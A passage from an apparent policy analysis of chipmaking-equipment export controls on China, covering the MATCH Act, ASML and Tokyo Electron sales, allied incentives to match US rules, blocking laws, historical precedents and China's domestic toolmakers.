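Only the exemption for equivalent controls directly rewards parallel restraint. Inclusion among the 33 countries depends on a government having the authority to control exports, even if it does not use it. Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted country-wide controls after American diplomacy, as the House Select Committee on the CCP noted, so their exemption seems partly to recognize that step. However, the rule's wording does not require them to keep those controls.

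The supplier with a harm of 6 gains 4 by selling alone. Suppose its country isn't on the exemption list and American licensing would stop 80 per cent of such sales. Its expected gain then falls to 0.8. If its government values deciding licences for itself at more than 0.8, the government does better to adopt equivalent controls and be exempt from American licensing. Concern about sovereignty had made allies resist American controls, but under the stricter exemption it gives them a reason to match those controls.

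A country among the 33 still expects to gain 4 from undercutting, unless its government fears removal from the list. A threat of removal is more credible than a threat to sell, because removal gives the buyer nothing. Removal would still damage relations with an ally and depend on foreign firms obeying American law. The House committee recommended it as a last resort if allies did not align, and the MATCH Act would set a deadline.

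The exemption for named countries covers exports from those countries, so it does not automatically protect their firms' factories elsewhere. The committee reported that the rules reached production in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including production by subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies. A Japanese firm, for example, could therefore not avoid Japanese controls by shipping controlled equipment from Malaysia.

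The Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its controls from 1 April 2025, although its exemption did not require it to. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) described the number of goods affected as very limited. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reported that the changes closely followed American policy.

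### Gaps between the three sets of controls

By 2025 the three countries had fairly similar controls on equipment used only for advanced chips, but they differed much more over who could buy other chipmaking equipment.

An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell any American-made equipment to a company on the Entity List. ASML and Tokyo Electron usually do not, because the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict some tools for some users, but not all tools and services to listed companies. The December 2024 US rule could have closed much of this gap, but it exempted both countries. Even where it applies, it covers fewer types of foreign-made tools than the rules for American tools do.

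Rules aimed at particular factories leave another gap. A chipmaker can order a tool for a plant that makes older chips, then move it or use it to make more advanced ones. Chinese orders for ASML's 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because the Dutch had restricted them. The buyers said the 1980i machines were for factories making older chips, but the 1980i can also help make 7-nanometre chips, although slowly and with more waste.

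In a separate dispute over servicing, the United States was urging the Dutch in 2024 to stop companies from maintaining sensitive machines they had already sold to China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ASML applied in 2023 and 2024 for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. The United States had approved none of the applications the House committee saw. But ASML could usually send parts and staff from the Netherlands without American permission, and it has a repair centre in Beijing.

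Controls on components matter because a Chinese toolmaker that cannot buy a finished machine may still buy foreign lenses, lasers or other parts to build its own. The United States restricted both equipment and components, and in December 2022 it put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. The House committee still considered the controls too narrow and recommended restricting more parts.

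American licensing was looser than the rules alone suggest. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has been on the Entity List since December 2020. Between then and the end of 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates, and the United States approved 149. The approved tools were probably for older chips. Still, the allies could reasonably point out that American firms were also supplying a company that Washington wanted allied firms to avoid.

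### What the toolmakers sold to China

The five leading toolmakers' combined revenue from China rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024, according to the House committee's data. These totals include servicing as well as machines, and the companies' financial years end at different times. Chinese orders also became much more important to the individual companies:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
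|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of total revenue from China** | | | |
| Five toolmakers together | 25% | | 39% |
| Tokyo Electron | | | 44% |
| Lam Research | | About 26% | About 42% |
| ASML | | | 36% |
| Applied Materials | | | 36% |
| **Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number** | | | |
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

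The 2024 shares for Tokyo Electron, ASML and Applied Materials come from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The Lam figures follow from the House committee's data on Lam's sales to restricted companies, and imply that its revenue from China was about $4.4 billion in 2023 and $6.3 billion in 2024.

China's share of ASML's business depends on the measure used. China took 59 per cent of the company's lithography machines in 2024 but provided 36 per cent of its revenue, because ASML could not sell China its most expensive machines. Tom's Hardware put ASML's Chinese sales in the third quarter of 2024 at €2.79 billion, about half of the company's total. That share appears to exclude servicing, which would make it higher than China's share of total revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites estimates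 of $1 billion to $1.5 billion in servicing revenue, out of as much as $9 billion in Chinese sales that the MATCH Act could put at risk.

### Undercutting and stockpiling

Sales to China would also rise if Chinese firms were stockpiling machines before new controls took effect or building more factories, so rising sales do not show that allied firms were undercutting American ones. A supplier can undercut another only after the other has refused to sell, whereas a buyer can stockpile while every supplier is still willing to sell.

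Sales to companies already on American restriction lists are the best evidence of undercutting. The three American toolmakers sold these companies $786 million of equipment in 2024, down 56 per cent from about $1.8 billion in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than three times as much as in 2022. These two allied firms sold less than the American firms in 2022 but more than five times as much in 2024.

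But American sales fell by only about $1 billion, while allied sales rose by at least $2.8 billion. Lost American orders therefore cannot account for much more than a third of the increase, unless American sales would otherwise have grown. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which American firms do not make, so most of its sales probably did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms, so its sales are more likely to have replaced theirs. Washington also added companies to its lists during those years, so some of the increase came from existing customers that were newly restricted.

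Some buyers found another way round the American rules, one that did not require a foreign supplier. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies not yet listed, which it was still allowed to supply, grew by about $2 billion. Washington had listed these companies too by February 2025. The committee suspected that they had taken over the work of the companies already restricted.

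The delay in introducing the Dutch controls encouraged Chinese buyers to stockpile equipment. Schreinemacher had wanted to give companies time to adapt. The first Dutch licence requirement took effect more than seven months after the January 2023 understanding, and ASML held licences to ship some of its newest immersion machines until the end of that year. Weeks before that deadline, ASML cancelled some of the remaining shipments at the request of US officials, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says that the Dutch government also withdrew part of a licence, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

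If Chinese firms were mainly stockpiling, their purchases should have fallen later. China's share of ASML's revenue did fall, from 36 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. That is consistent with stockpiling, but tighter controls and strong demand elsewhere would also reduce the share. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers still bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. How long those machines remain useful depends partly on whether ASML can keep servicing them.

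## The MATCH Act and alignment under threat

When the United States extended its licensing to foreign-made chip tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan without requiring them to match its controls. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies a deadline to match US controls. If they missed it, US agencies would have to apply American controls to their exports.

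The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Congressional leaders later agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary consent on 3 December, Eastland reports. He had not previously signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

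At that point Congress had not released the defence bill or held the final votes on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made few changes to the act, so the two versions published in April are the best guide to its contents.

### Machines, factories and servicing

The House version of the MATCH Act, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would restrict "key chokepoint" equipment throughout China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A tool or component qualifies if none of these countries makes it both in high volume and to a standard comparable to the market leader's.

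The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines this more precisely. Production is sufficient if it could meet 75 per cent of those countries' current demand. A tool is comparable if makers of advanced chips elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy it as the leading product. In effect, the test is for whether the equipment is a critical input.

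The Senate bill covers equipment including immersion DUV lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep holes at low temperature. House members dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the one on immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

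The House version would apply stricter controls to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, all facilities of SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, and China's own toolmakers. The Senate bill adds Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong. Covering whole companies is meant to stop them from ordering tools for an older plant and then moving the tools to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

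For these factories, the controls could apply to a foreign machine containing any amount of controlled American content. In 2018 the threshold was 25 per cent.

Both versions define servicing broadly enough to include remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. The Senate bill would require a licence for servicing and require officials to refuse it. The House version requires a licence, and Eastland reports that the final bill also does not ban servicing outright. How much this helps ASML depends on how officials decide applications. Under the House version, officials would certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", a phrase that comes directly after a clause setting a presumption of denial for exports. The phrase could mean that officials should refuse most servicing too, or only that they should treat American and allied firms alike.

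### The deadline and the equivalence test

| | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify equipment and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Expiry of the Act | None | After five years |

The House bill also began with a 150-day deadline. To extend the deadline, officials would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps towards matching, and that the delay served national security despite the risk of stockpiling. Even without an extension, 240 days is slightly longer than the gap between the January 2023 understanding and the first Dutch licence requirement. During that gap, Chinese firms bought heavily.

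According to ChinaTalk, the bill would make American controls almost impossible for a president to undo. The five-year limit in the House version would make them much less permanent. An ally that expected the Act to lapse would have less reason to change its own law.

An ally could adopt controls and licensing policies that differ from American ones but have "the same practical effect". This *equivalence test* covers how officials decide license applications as well as the text of the rules. If an ally that had met this test later materially weakened its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding out. Under the House version, lenient licensing counts as weakening.

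The Act therefore sets out all five terms of a conditional commitment, including two terms that the parties to the January 2023 understanding never made public: the equivalence test and the consequence of a breach. But only American officials would decide whether an ally had met the terms, and the Netherlands would have no similar power to judge American licensing.

If an ally did not match, the House version would require the Commerce Department to control chokepoint equipment exported from that country. The department could do so directly, by removing existing exemptions, or by restricting the use of American components. It would also have to prohibit exports from that country to the listed factories. The Senate bill has similar requirements, but officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security.

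The two versions differ in how they treat an ally that matches when another does not. In the Senate bill, officials certify each country separately. In the House version, one country's failure to match triggers a licence requirement for all servicing at the listed factories. Read literally, that would include ASML's servicing even if the Netherlands had matched and Japan had not. Officials could then lift the requirement for the Netherlands but would not have to.

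The House version also makes some American restraint conditional. One clause provides that nothing in the Act directs officials to impose on American firms any controls that allied controls do not match in practice. In 2022 the United States imposed controls first and waited for its allies to follow. The clause would let it avoid doing so again.

### When an ally should match

The MATCH Act changes an ally's choice between selling and withholding, because American officials may stop the sale even if the ally allows it. The ally is then partly choosing whether its own government or the United States controls the licensing.

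Suppose an ally gains g by selling, and American controls would stop a fraction q of its sales if it refused to match. Let v be the value it places on deciding licences itself, and k the cost that others, such as China, impose on it for matching. If matching ends the sales, it is the better choice when

v − k > (1 − q)g

The supplier with a harm of 6 gains 4 by selling alone. Suppose its government values control over its own licences at 2.

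| Situation | Value of matching | Value of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American controls would stop 80% of sales | 2 | 0.8 | Match |
| A blocking law keeps firms selling, so American controls stop only 30% | 2 | 2.8 | Refuse |
| American controls would stop 80%, but China imposes a cost of 1.5 for matching | 0.5 | 0.8 | Refuse |
| The same, but the United States offers compensation worth 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | Match |

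The Senate bill would have officials assess positive incentives for allies, and it calls a diplomatic agreement the best and most sustainable route to alignment. As the last row shows, an incentive can be worth adding to a threat because it only has to cover the gap between matching and refusing, which is 0.3 here.

A strict equivalence test can also let more sales reach the buyer than a looser one would. In the second row, the ally refuses to match and 70 per cent of its sales go ahead. If the United States instead accepted a match that let the ally approve a quarter of its sales, matching would be worth 3 to the ally, more than the 2.8 it gets by refusing. The ally would then match, and the buyer would receive much less.

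The Act would make the American threat more credible by leaving the president little discretion to withdraw it, though officials could still judge an ally's controls generously. For ASML, q is probably high because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for lithography machines. The House version lists such light sources among the components for officials to consider.

The threat could also make matching less costly for each ally. If the Netherlands and Japan each expect the other either to match or to come under American controls, each has less to fear from restricting its own firms. Cooperation in an assurance game depends on this kind of reassurance, though here a third country provides it through coercion.

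### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argue mainly that allied firms are undercutting American ones. The *STATEMENT* of the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign-policy group, complains that Dutch and Japanese firms can sell and service tools in China where American firms cannot. The complaint is clearly true of servicing but weaker on lost sales, because lost American orders can explain little more than a third of the rise in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies between 2022 and 2024.

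The sponsors also want to deny China tools it cannot make itself, as the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* explains. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without such tools "China can't make their own chips". That overstates the effect of a ban on new sales, since Chinese factories already have hundreds of DUV machines. Restricting servicing would affect those machines too, which is why both sides care so much about it.

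The Dutch government objects first to the threat itself. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. It cited both sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Supporters can answer that the bill gives the Netherlands time to write its own rules, but those rules must have the same effect as Washington's, which leaves the Dutch government little to decide.

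*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. Supporters can point out that ASML could still sell equipment outside the chokepoint list to factories that make older chips. But officials could add many older lithography machines to the list, because China has no maker comparable to ASML for those either. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Canon among the bill's main targets. Canon's light-based machines are all older types, though it also sells a newer machine that stamps circuit patterns instead of projecting them.

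China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that American pressure to restrict its exports had become more "economically motivated". Part of the House version supports his suspicion, because it bars officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. But American toolmakers don't make lithography machines, so they would not win the orders ASML lost. They could even lose business if Chinese factories that couldn't get ASML's machines bought fewer tools of every kind.

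China objects to the bill and has warned of countermeasures, the Russian technology outlet CNews reports in *Готовим меры против США* (2026). Beijing considers it improper to apply American law to foreign companies' trade with China. The United States replies that it is controlling the use of its own technology. That argument is harder to make for a Dutch machine whose only American connection is a chip from a factory that uses American tools. China has since made similar claims to control foreign goods that contain its minerals.

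### Laws against compliance

CNews, citing Reuters, reports that Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the MATCH Act. If the act passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to apply it and would consider countermeasures. A trade expert suggested using the European Union's Blocking Statute. A *blocking law* forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted its statute in November 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran.

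The European Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the statute's list of foreign laws. European companies would then be forbidden to comply with it without the Commission's permission, which they could request if refusing to comply would seriously damage their interests. They could also sue for losses the Act caused them.

The statute has a poor record of changing what firms do. The EU last extended it in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Large European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway, because they depended far more on American banks and customers than on Iran. A company can also give a commercial reason for leaving, and it is hard to prove that American law was the real reason. ASML would be in a similar position, so the statute might reduce q very little. It could still help the Dutch government in negotiations by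 making the dispute a European one.

The statute applies only to foreign laws. If the Netherlands matched the American controls, ASML would be obeying Dutch law, so the statute would not help it sell.

China issued two stronger measures on 7 April 2026. Decree 835 lets its Ministry of Justice identify improper foreign measures and order companies not to follow them. Violators risk fines, asset freezes and a place on a "Malicious Entity List", according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire*. Decree 834 allows investigations of conduct that threatens Chinese supply chains. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* warns that a company could be investigated for ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions.

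Beijing has begun to use these powers. In August it ruled that a European Commission investigation of a Chinese e-commerce group was improper, according to Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026), US agencies have warned that China could penalise companies for following American export controls.

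These decrees could put ASML in breach of either American or Chinese law whatever it did. ASML might be safer if the Netherlands matched the American controls, because a Dutch rule on exports from the Netherlands is not extraterritorial and so gives Beijing less reason to invoke Decree 835. Decree 834 is broader and might still apply. But China can punish ASML less easily than a supplier it could replace, because severe penalties would also hurt Chinese chipmakers, which need ASML to keep their machines running.

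### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States tried to extend its export controls to allied firms in 1982, and the allies resisted. Western European companies had agreed to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American firms from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

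The ban threatened the pipeline because its turbines relied on rotors from the American company General Electric. The French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make the rotors under licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The extended ban applied even to contracts they had already signed.

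European governments told their companies to deliver. Britain used a blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, to forbid four companies to comply with the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship its compressors. The United States denied some American goods and technology to companies that delivered, but the shipments continued. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, citing an allied agreement to review trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied being part of any such agreement. The new pipeline began carrying Siberian gas to Western Europe in 1984.

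In the model's terms, European governments gained a lot from the sales, and their orders to deliver kept q low. They also doubted that the pipeline did them much harm, since they wanted the gas. They resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had ended an American grain embargo in 1981, and he extended the grain agreement with Moscow in July 1982, weeks after widening the pipeline ban.

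The MATCH Act gives allies notice and a way to keep their own licensing, neither of which Reagan offered. American toolmakers have already lost sales they would have made to the restricted Chinese companies. ASML would also find it harder to defy Washington than the turbine makers did, because it needs American components for every new machine. The turbine makers had only one set of deliveries to complete, and the critical part had a French source. But allies could object to the H200 chips that Washington has licensed for sale to China, as they objected to grain sales under Reagan.

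### When other countries follow a leader

*Coercive Cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Lisa Martin, distinguishes three situations in which countries join another country's economic sanctions. In *coincidence*, each government wants to impose sanctions whatever the others do. In *coadjustment*, governments would benefit from acting together, but each is tempted to let the others impose the sanctions. In *coercion*, one government is determined to act and the others would rather not, so it has to use threats or promises. The MATCH Act fits coercion, while conditional restraint by equally placed suppliers is closer to coadjustment.

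Martin's statistical study of 99 sanctions cases since 1945 measured cooperation partly by how many countries took part. More countries joined when an international institution had called for sanctions. Cooperation also tended to be greater when the leading country bore higher costs. Martin argued that these costs make the country's threats and promises more believable, because a government that has already borne them is less likely to give up. Countries also tended to join when others did, which is a better sign for conditional restraint than if they had left the sanctions to others.

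Her case studies help explain the pattern. In April 1982 Britain persuaded its partners in the European Community to ban imports from Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands. Through the Community, Britain could link the ban to other business, including a budget dispute, though Italy and Ireland dropped out in May. The United States had no comparable institution to build support for its Soviet pipeline ban that June. It also kept selling grain to the Soviet Union, avoiding a cost that might have convinced the Europeans to cooperate.

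The statistics do not prove that a government's willingness to bear costs causes others to join its sanctions. A government may accept high costs because it already expects others to join, and the data leave out sanctions that a government abandoned because nobody would follow. Export restraint also differs from sanctions because a single supplier that keeps selling may be enough to defeat it.

Michael Mastanduno reached a compatible conclusion about COCOM in *Economic Containment* (1992). He found that Western Europeans accepted a broad embargo largely because the Korean War had made them more afraid of the Soviet Union. Once that fear eased, they pressed for a shorter embargo list, and COCOM cut it sharply in 1954. COCOM's early success is often attributed instead to Western Europe's need for American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 did threaten to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods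 to the Soviet bloc, but presidents repeatedly granted exceptions.

He argued that COCOM worked best when the United States kept the list to goods of clear military value, applied the rules strictly to its own exporters and treated other members' requests fairly. In the 1970s the United States weakened the system by asking for many exceptions itself. American leadership in this sense differs from market dominance because it depends on the leader's conduct as well as what it can withhold.

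Threats had some success in the 1980s. The United States put pressure on neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden, which needed American technology, and they tightened their controls on re-exporting it. In 1985 Congress added an incentive by allowing countries outside COCOM to receive the same American licensing treatment as its members if their controls were comparable in practice to COCOM's. The MATCH Act's equivalence test is very similar to that condition. But the neutrals were mostly agreeing not to pass on American goods, while the Netherlands would be restricting machines that a Dutch company designs and builds.

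### China's controls on critical minerals

China is a dominant supplier too. It produces nearly all the world's primary gallium and refines about nine-tenths of its rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Gallium and germanium go into specialised chips and optical equipment. China has repeatedly restricted these exports soon after American or allied measures:

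| In force or announced | Chinese measure | What came shortly before | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports to all countries | Publication of the first Dutch chip-tool rules | No end date |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | New American chip controls | Suspended until 27 November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licences for exports of seven rare earths | New American tariffs | No end date |
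| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including on foreign-made goods | An American rule covering companies at least half-owned by listed firms | Suspended until 10 November 2026 |

China said it was protecting its national security and that its licensing requirements were not a ban on trade. But the timing suggests it also wanted to make other governments reconsider their own controls. That makes these measures closer to sanctions than to restraint.

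China's October 2025 rules borrowed from the American approach. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips or chipmaking tools. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could have needed permission from both Washington and Beijing to export the same machine.

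Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended its ownership rule, each for a year from 10 November 2025. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, but kept the older licence requirements. Both Chinese suspensions have passed their original end dates, so whether they still apply depends on any later notice from China's Ministry of Commerce.

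The truce is good evidence that a buyer with critical inputs of its own can weaken restraint, since the United States gave up an export control as part of it. The MATCH Act would make a similar bargain over chip tools harder, because the president could not easily suspend controls that Congress had required. China might then have more to gain by pressuring the Netherlands and Japan. In the model, that pressure would raise k, the cost of matching, so Washington would have to offer its allies more to make matching worthwhile.

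## How buyers and new suppliers respond to restraint

China's mineral controls were meant to change other governments' policies. A buyer can also respond by reducing the harm from a supplier's refusal to sell. It can stockpile, smuggle or work its older equipment harder, but these measures mostly gain it time to build its own supply.

### Stockpiling

Buyers can stockpile only while suppliers are still selling, so they need warning of a restriction. Chinese chipmakers had plenty. After the Dutch restricted ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, they bought about 90 of the older 1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, according to an estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. The estimate is by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants to ban such sales. The group counted 343 immersion machines imported since 2012,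 excluding those in foreign-owned factories, but did not count how many still work.

Nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's published accounts, but they are plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, so the estimate puts China's share at 70 per cent, the same as in the House committee's data, though the two figures may share a source.

The main cost of stockpiling is the money it ties up. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, a machine bought three years before the factory needs it costs about a third more, which is worth paying if the alternative is no machine. The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports, but yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing the machines. Chinese factories have prepared for that by hiring independent engineers and buying grey-market parts.

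### Smuggling and disguised purchases

Smuggling works best for small items such as parts and drawings. A lithography machine is far harder to smuggle because the buyer needs the maker's engineers to install it. Chinese chipmakers have more often hidden who was buying, which the House Select Committee on the CCP calls "entity obfuscation". An order through an unlisted company takes no longer than an ordinary one, and it works until officials add that company to the list.

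Pakistan obtained its centrifuges mainly by smuggling. In the early 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms made the parts. Pakistan then bought components from European companies, often as separate items with ordinary industrial uses, and had working centrifuges by 1978.

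### Working older equipment harder

After the Dutch refused to license EUV machines in 2019, Chinese chipmakers used DUV machines to make chips that other firms make with EUV. They print a single layer in several exposures, each adding part of the pattern. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips this way by 2022.

Each extra exposure takes machine time and can misalign the pattern. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 40 per cent instead of the usual 80. Chipmakers rarely publish yields, and yields are lower for larger chips, so 40 per cent is a rough guide.

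At that yield, a factory must process two wafers to get the good chips it would normally get from one. If each wafer also needs twice as many exposures, every good chip uses four times the lithography capacity, so 100 machines would produce only as many good chips as 25 normally would. A government that wants AI processors for its own purposes may accept this inefficiency, while a phone maker with foreign competitors may not. Chinese chipmakers also cannot shrink features any further with the tools they have, according to David Dai of Bernstein.

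### When a newcomer enters the market

Building a domestic supply takes longest, and whether a firm attempts it depends partly on how long it expects restraint to last. Suppose foreign suppliers withhold sales of $8 billion a year, and a newcomer could take them all at a profit margin of 25 per cent, earning $2 billion a year. If it expects restraint to last indefinitely, those profits are worth $20 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent ($2 billion ÷ 0.10). If entering the market costs $15 billion, the newcomer gains $5 billion and enters.

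Suppose there is an even chance that foreign suppliers return before the newcomer has sold anything, and that it then sells nothing. Its expected profit is worth only $10 billion, less than its $15 billion cost, so it stays out. Any chance of return above 25 per cent is enough to deter it.

| What the newcomer expects | Value of its profit | Does it enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers never return | $20 billion | Yes |
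| An even chance that they return before it sells anything | $10 billion | No |
| They return after it has sold for five years | $7.6 billion | No |
| They never return, but its sales start four years late | $13.7 billion | No |

Reversible restraint therefore gives newcomers less reason to enter than permanent restraint does. Conditional restraint is reversible because a sale by one member can release the others. The doubt that makes suppliers hesitate to join may also make a rival's investors hesitate. By the same reasoning, a congressional ban would encourage Chinese toolmakers more than a licensing policy that a president could change. The five-year limit in the House version of the MATCH Act would reduce that encouragement only if people believed Congress would let the act lapse.

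But a buyer's government can remove most of the newcomer's risk. If there is an even chance that foreign suppliers will return, a subsidy of just over $5 billion is enough to bring the newcomer in. The government can also guarantee it customers. Since the end of 2025, China has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new factory capacity from domestic toolmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Toolmakers with that guarantee have much less to fear from the return of foreign supply, so it is probably too late for a foreign supplier to discourage them by keeping its restraint reversible.

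The example also assumes a single newcomer. An industry association official says in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* that China has dozens, with no major differences between their products. If competition cut the margin to 15 per cent, the whole market would be worth $12 billion, less than the cost of one entry. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that revenue rose by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent at nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. State money lets firms stay in a market that private investors might leave.

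### Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers have over a quarter of their home market, but Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives 35 per cent for 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. Part of the difference comes from whether the share is measured by spending or by equipment installed. Writing in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*) cites a Chinese research firm that put the domestic share at 23 per cent of factories' spending on new equipment in 2025, but 35 per cent of the equipment installed. The share of spending is lower because foreign tools cost more.

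The 35 per cent figure probably covers only tools installed during 2025, although ETNews takes it to cover all the tools in the factories. If the total stock had grown by a fifth that year, 85 per cent of the new tools would have had to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the stock from 25 to 35 per cent.

Estimates for particular tools differ even more. The table compares figures from Yole Group with two sets that Tom's Hardware reported. One set is from China's semiconductor industry association. The other appears in *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* and comes partly from the research firm Ijiwei.

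| Type of tool | Yole Group | Industry association | Ijiwei and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 30% | Over 40% | 50–60%, for older chips |
| Deposition | Over 30% | Over 40% | 20–30% |
| Measurement and inspection | About 12% | 25% | |
| Lithography | | 18% | Under 5% |

The association's figure of 18 per cent for lithography is the hardest to believe. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese firms' share of the world lithography market at only 0.2 per cent in 2025. If China buys about a third of the world's lithography equipment, those firms supply less than 1 per cent of their home market by value. The 18 per cent must include many cheap machines, or machines for packaging finished chips. The paper puts Chinese firms' world share at 12.6 per cent for tools that polish wafers flat, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, and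 9.8 per cent for deposition.

### Progress on lithography

In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion DUV machines. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, relies on one unnamed person, who said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes roughly 130 a year. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna still imports many critical parts from Japan, so export controls could restrict its production too.

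According to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023 that has had little success, and SMEE's engineers have since joined Aishengna.

Forecasters disagree about how soon China will produce immersion machines at scale. TrendForce (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years, but thinks EUV machines unlikely within a decade. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale immersion production only in the mid-2030s. The July news concerned five machines sent out for testing, not commercial-scale production, although ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents it as an embarrassment for that forecast.

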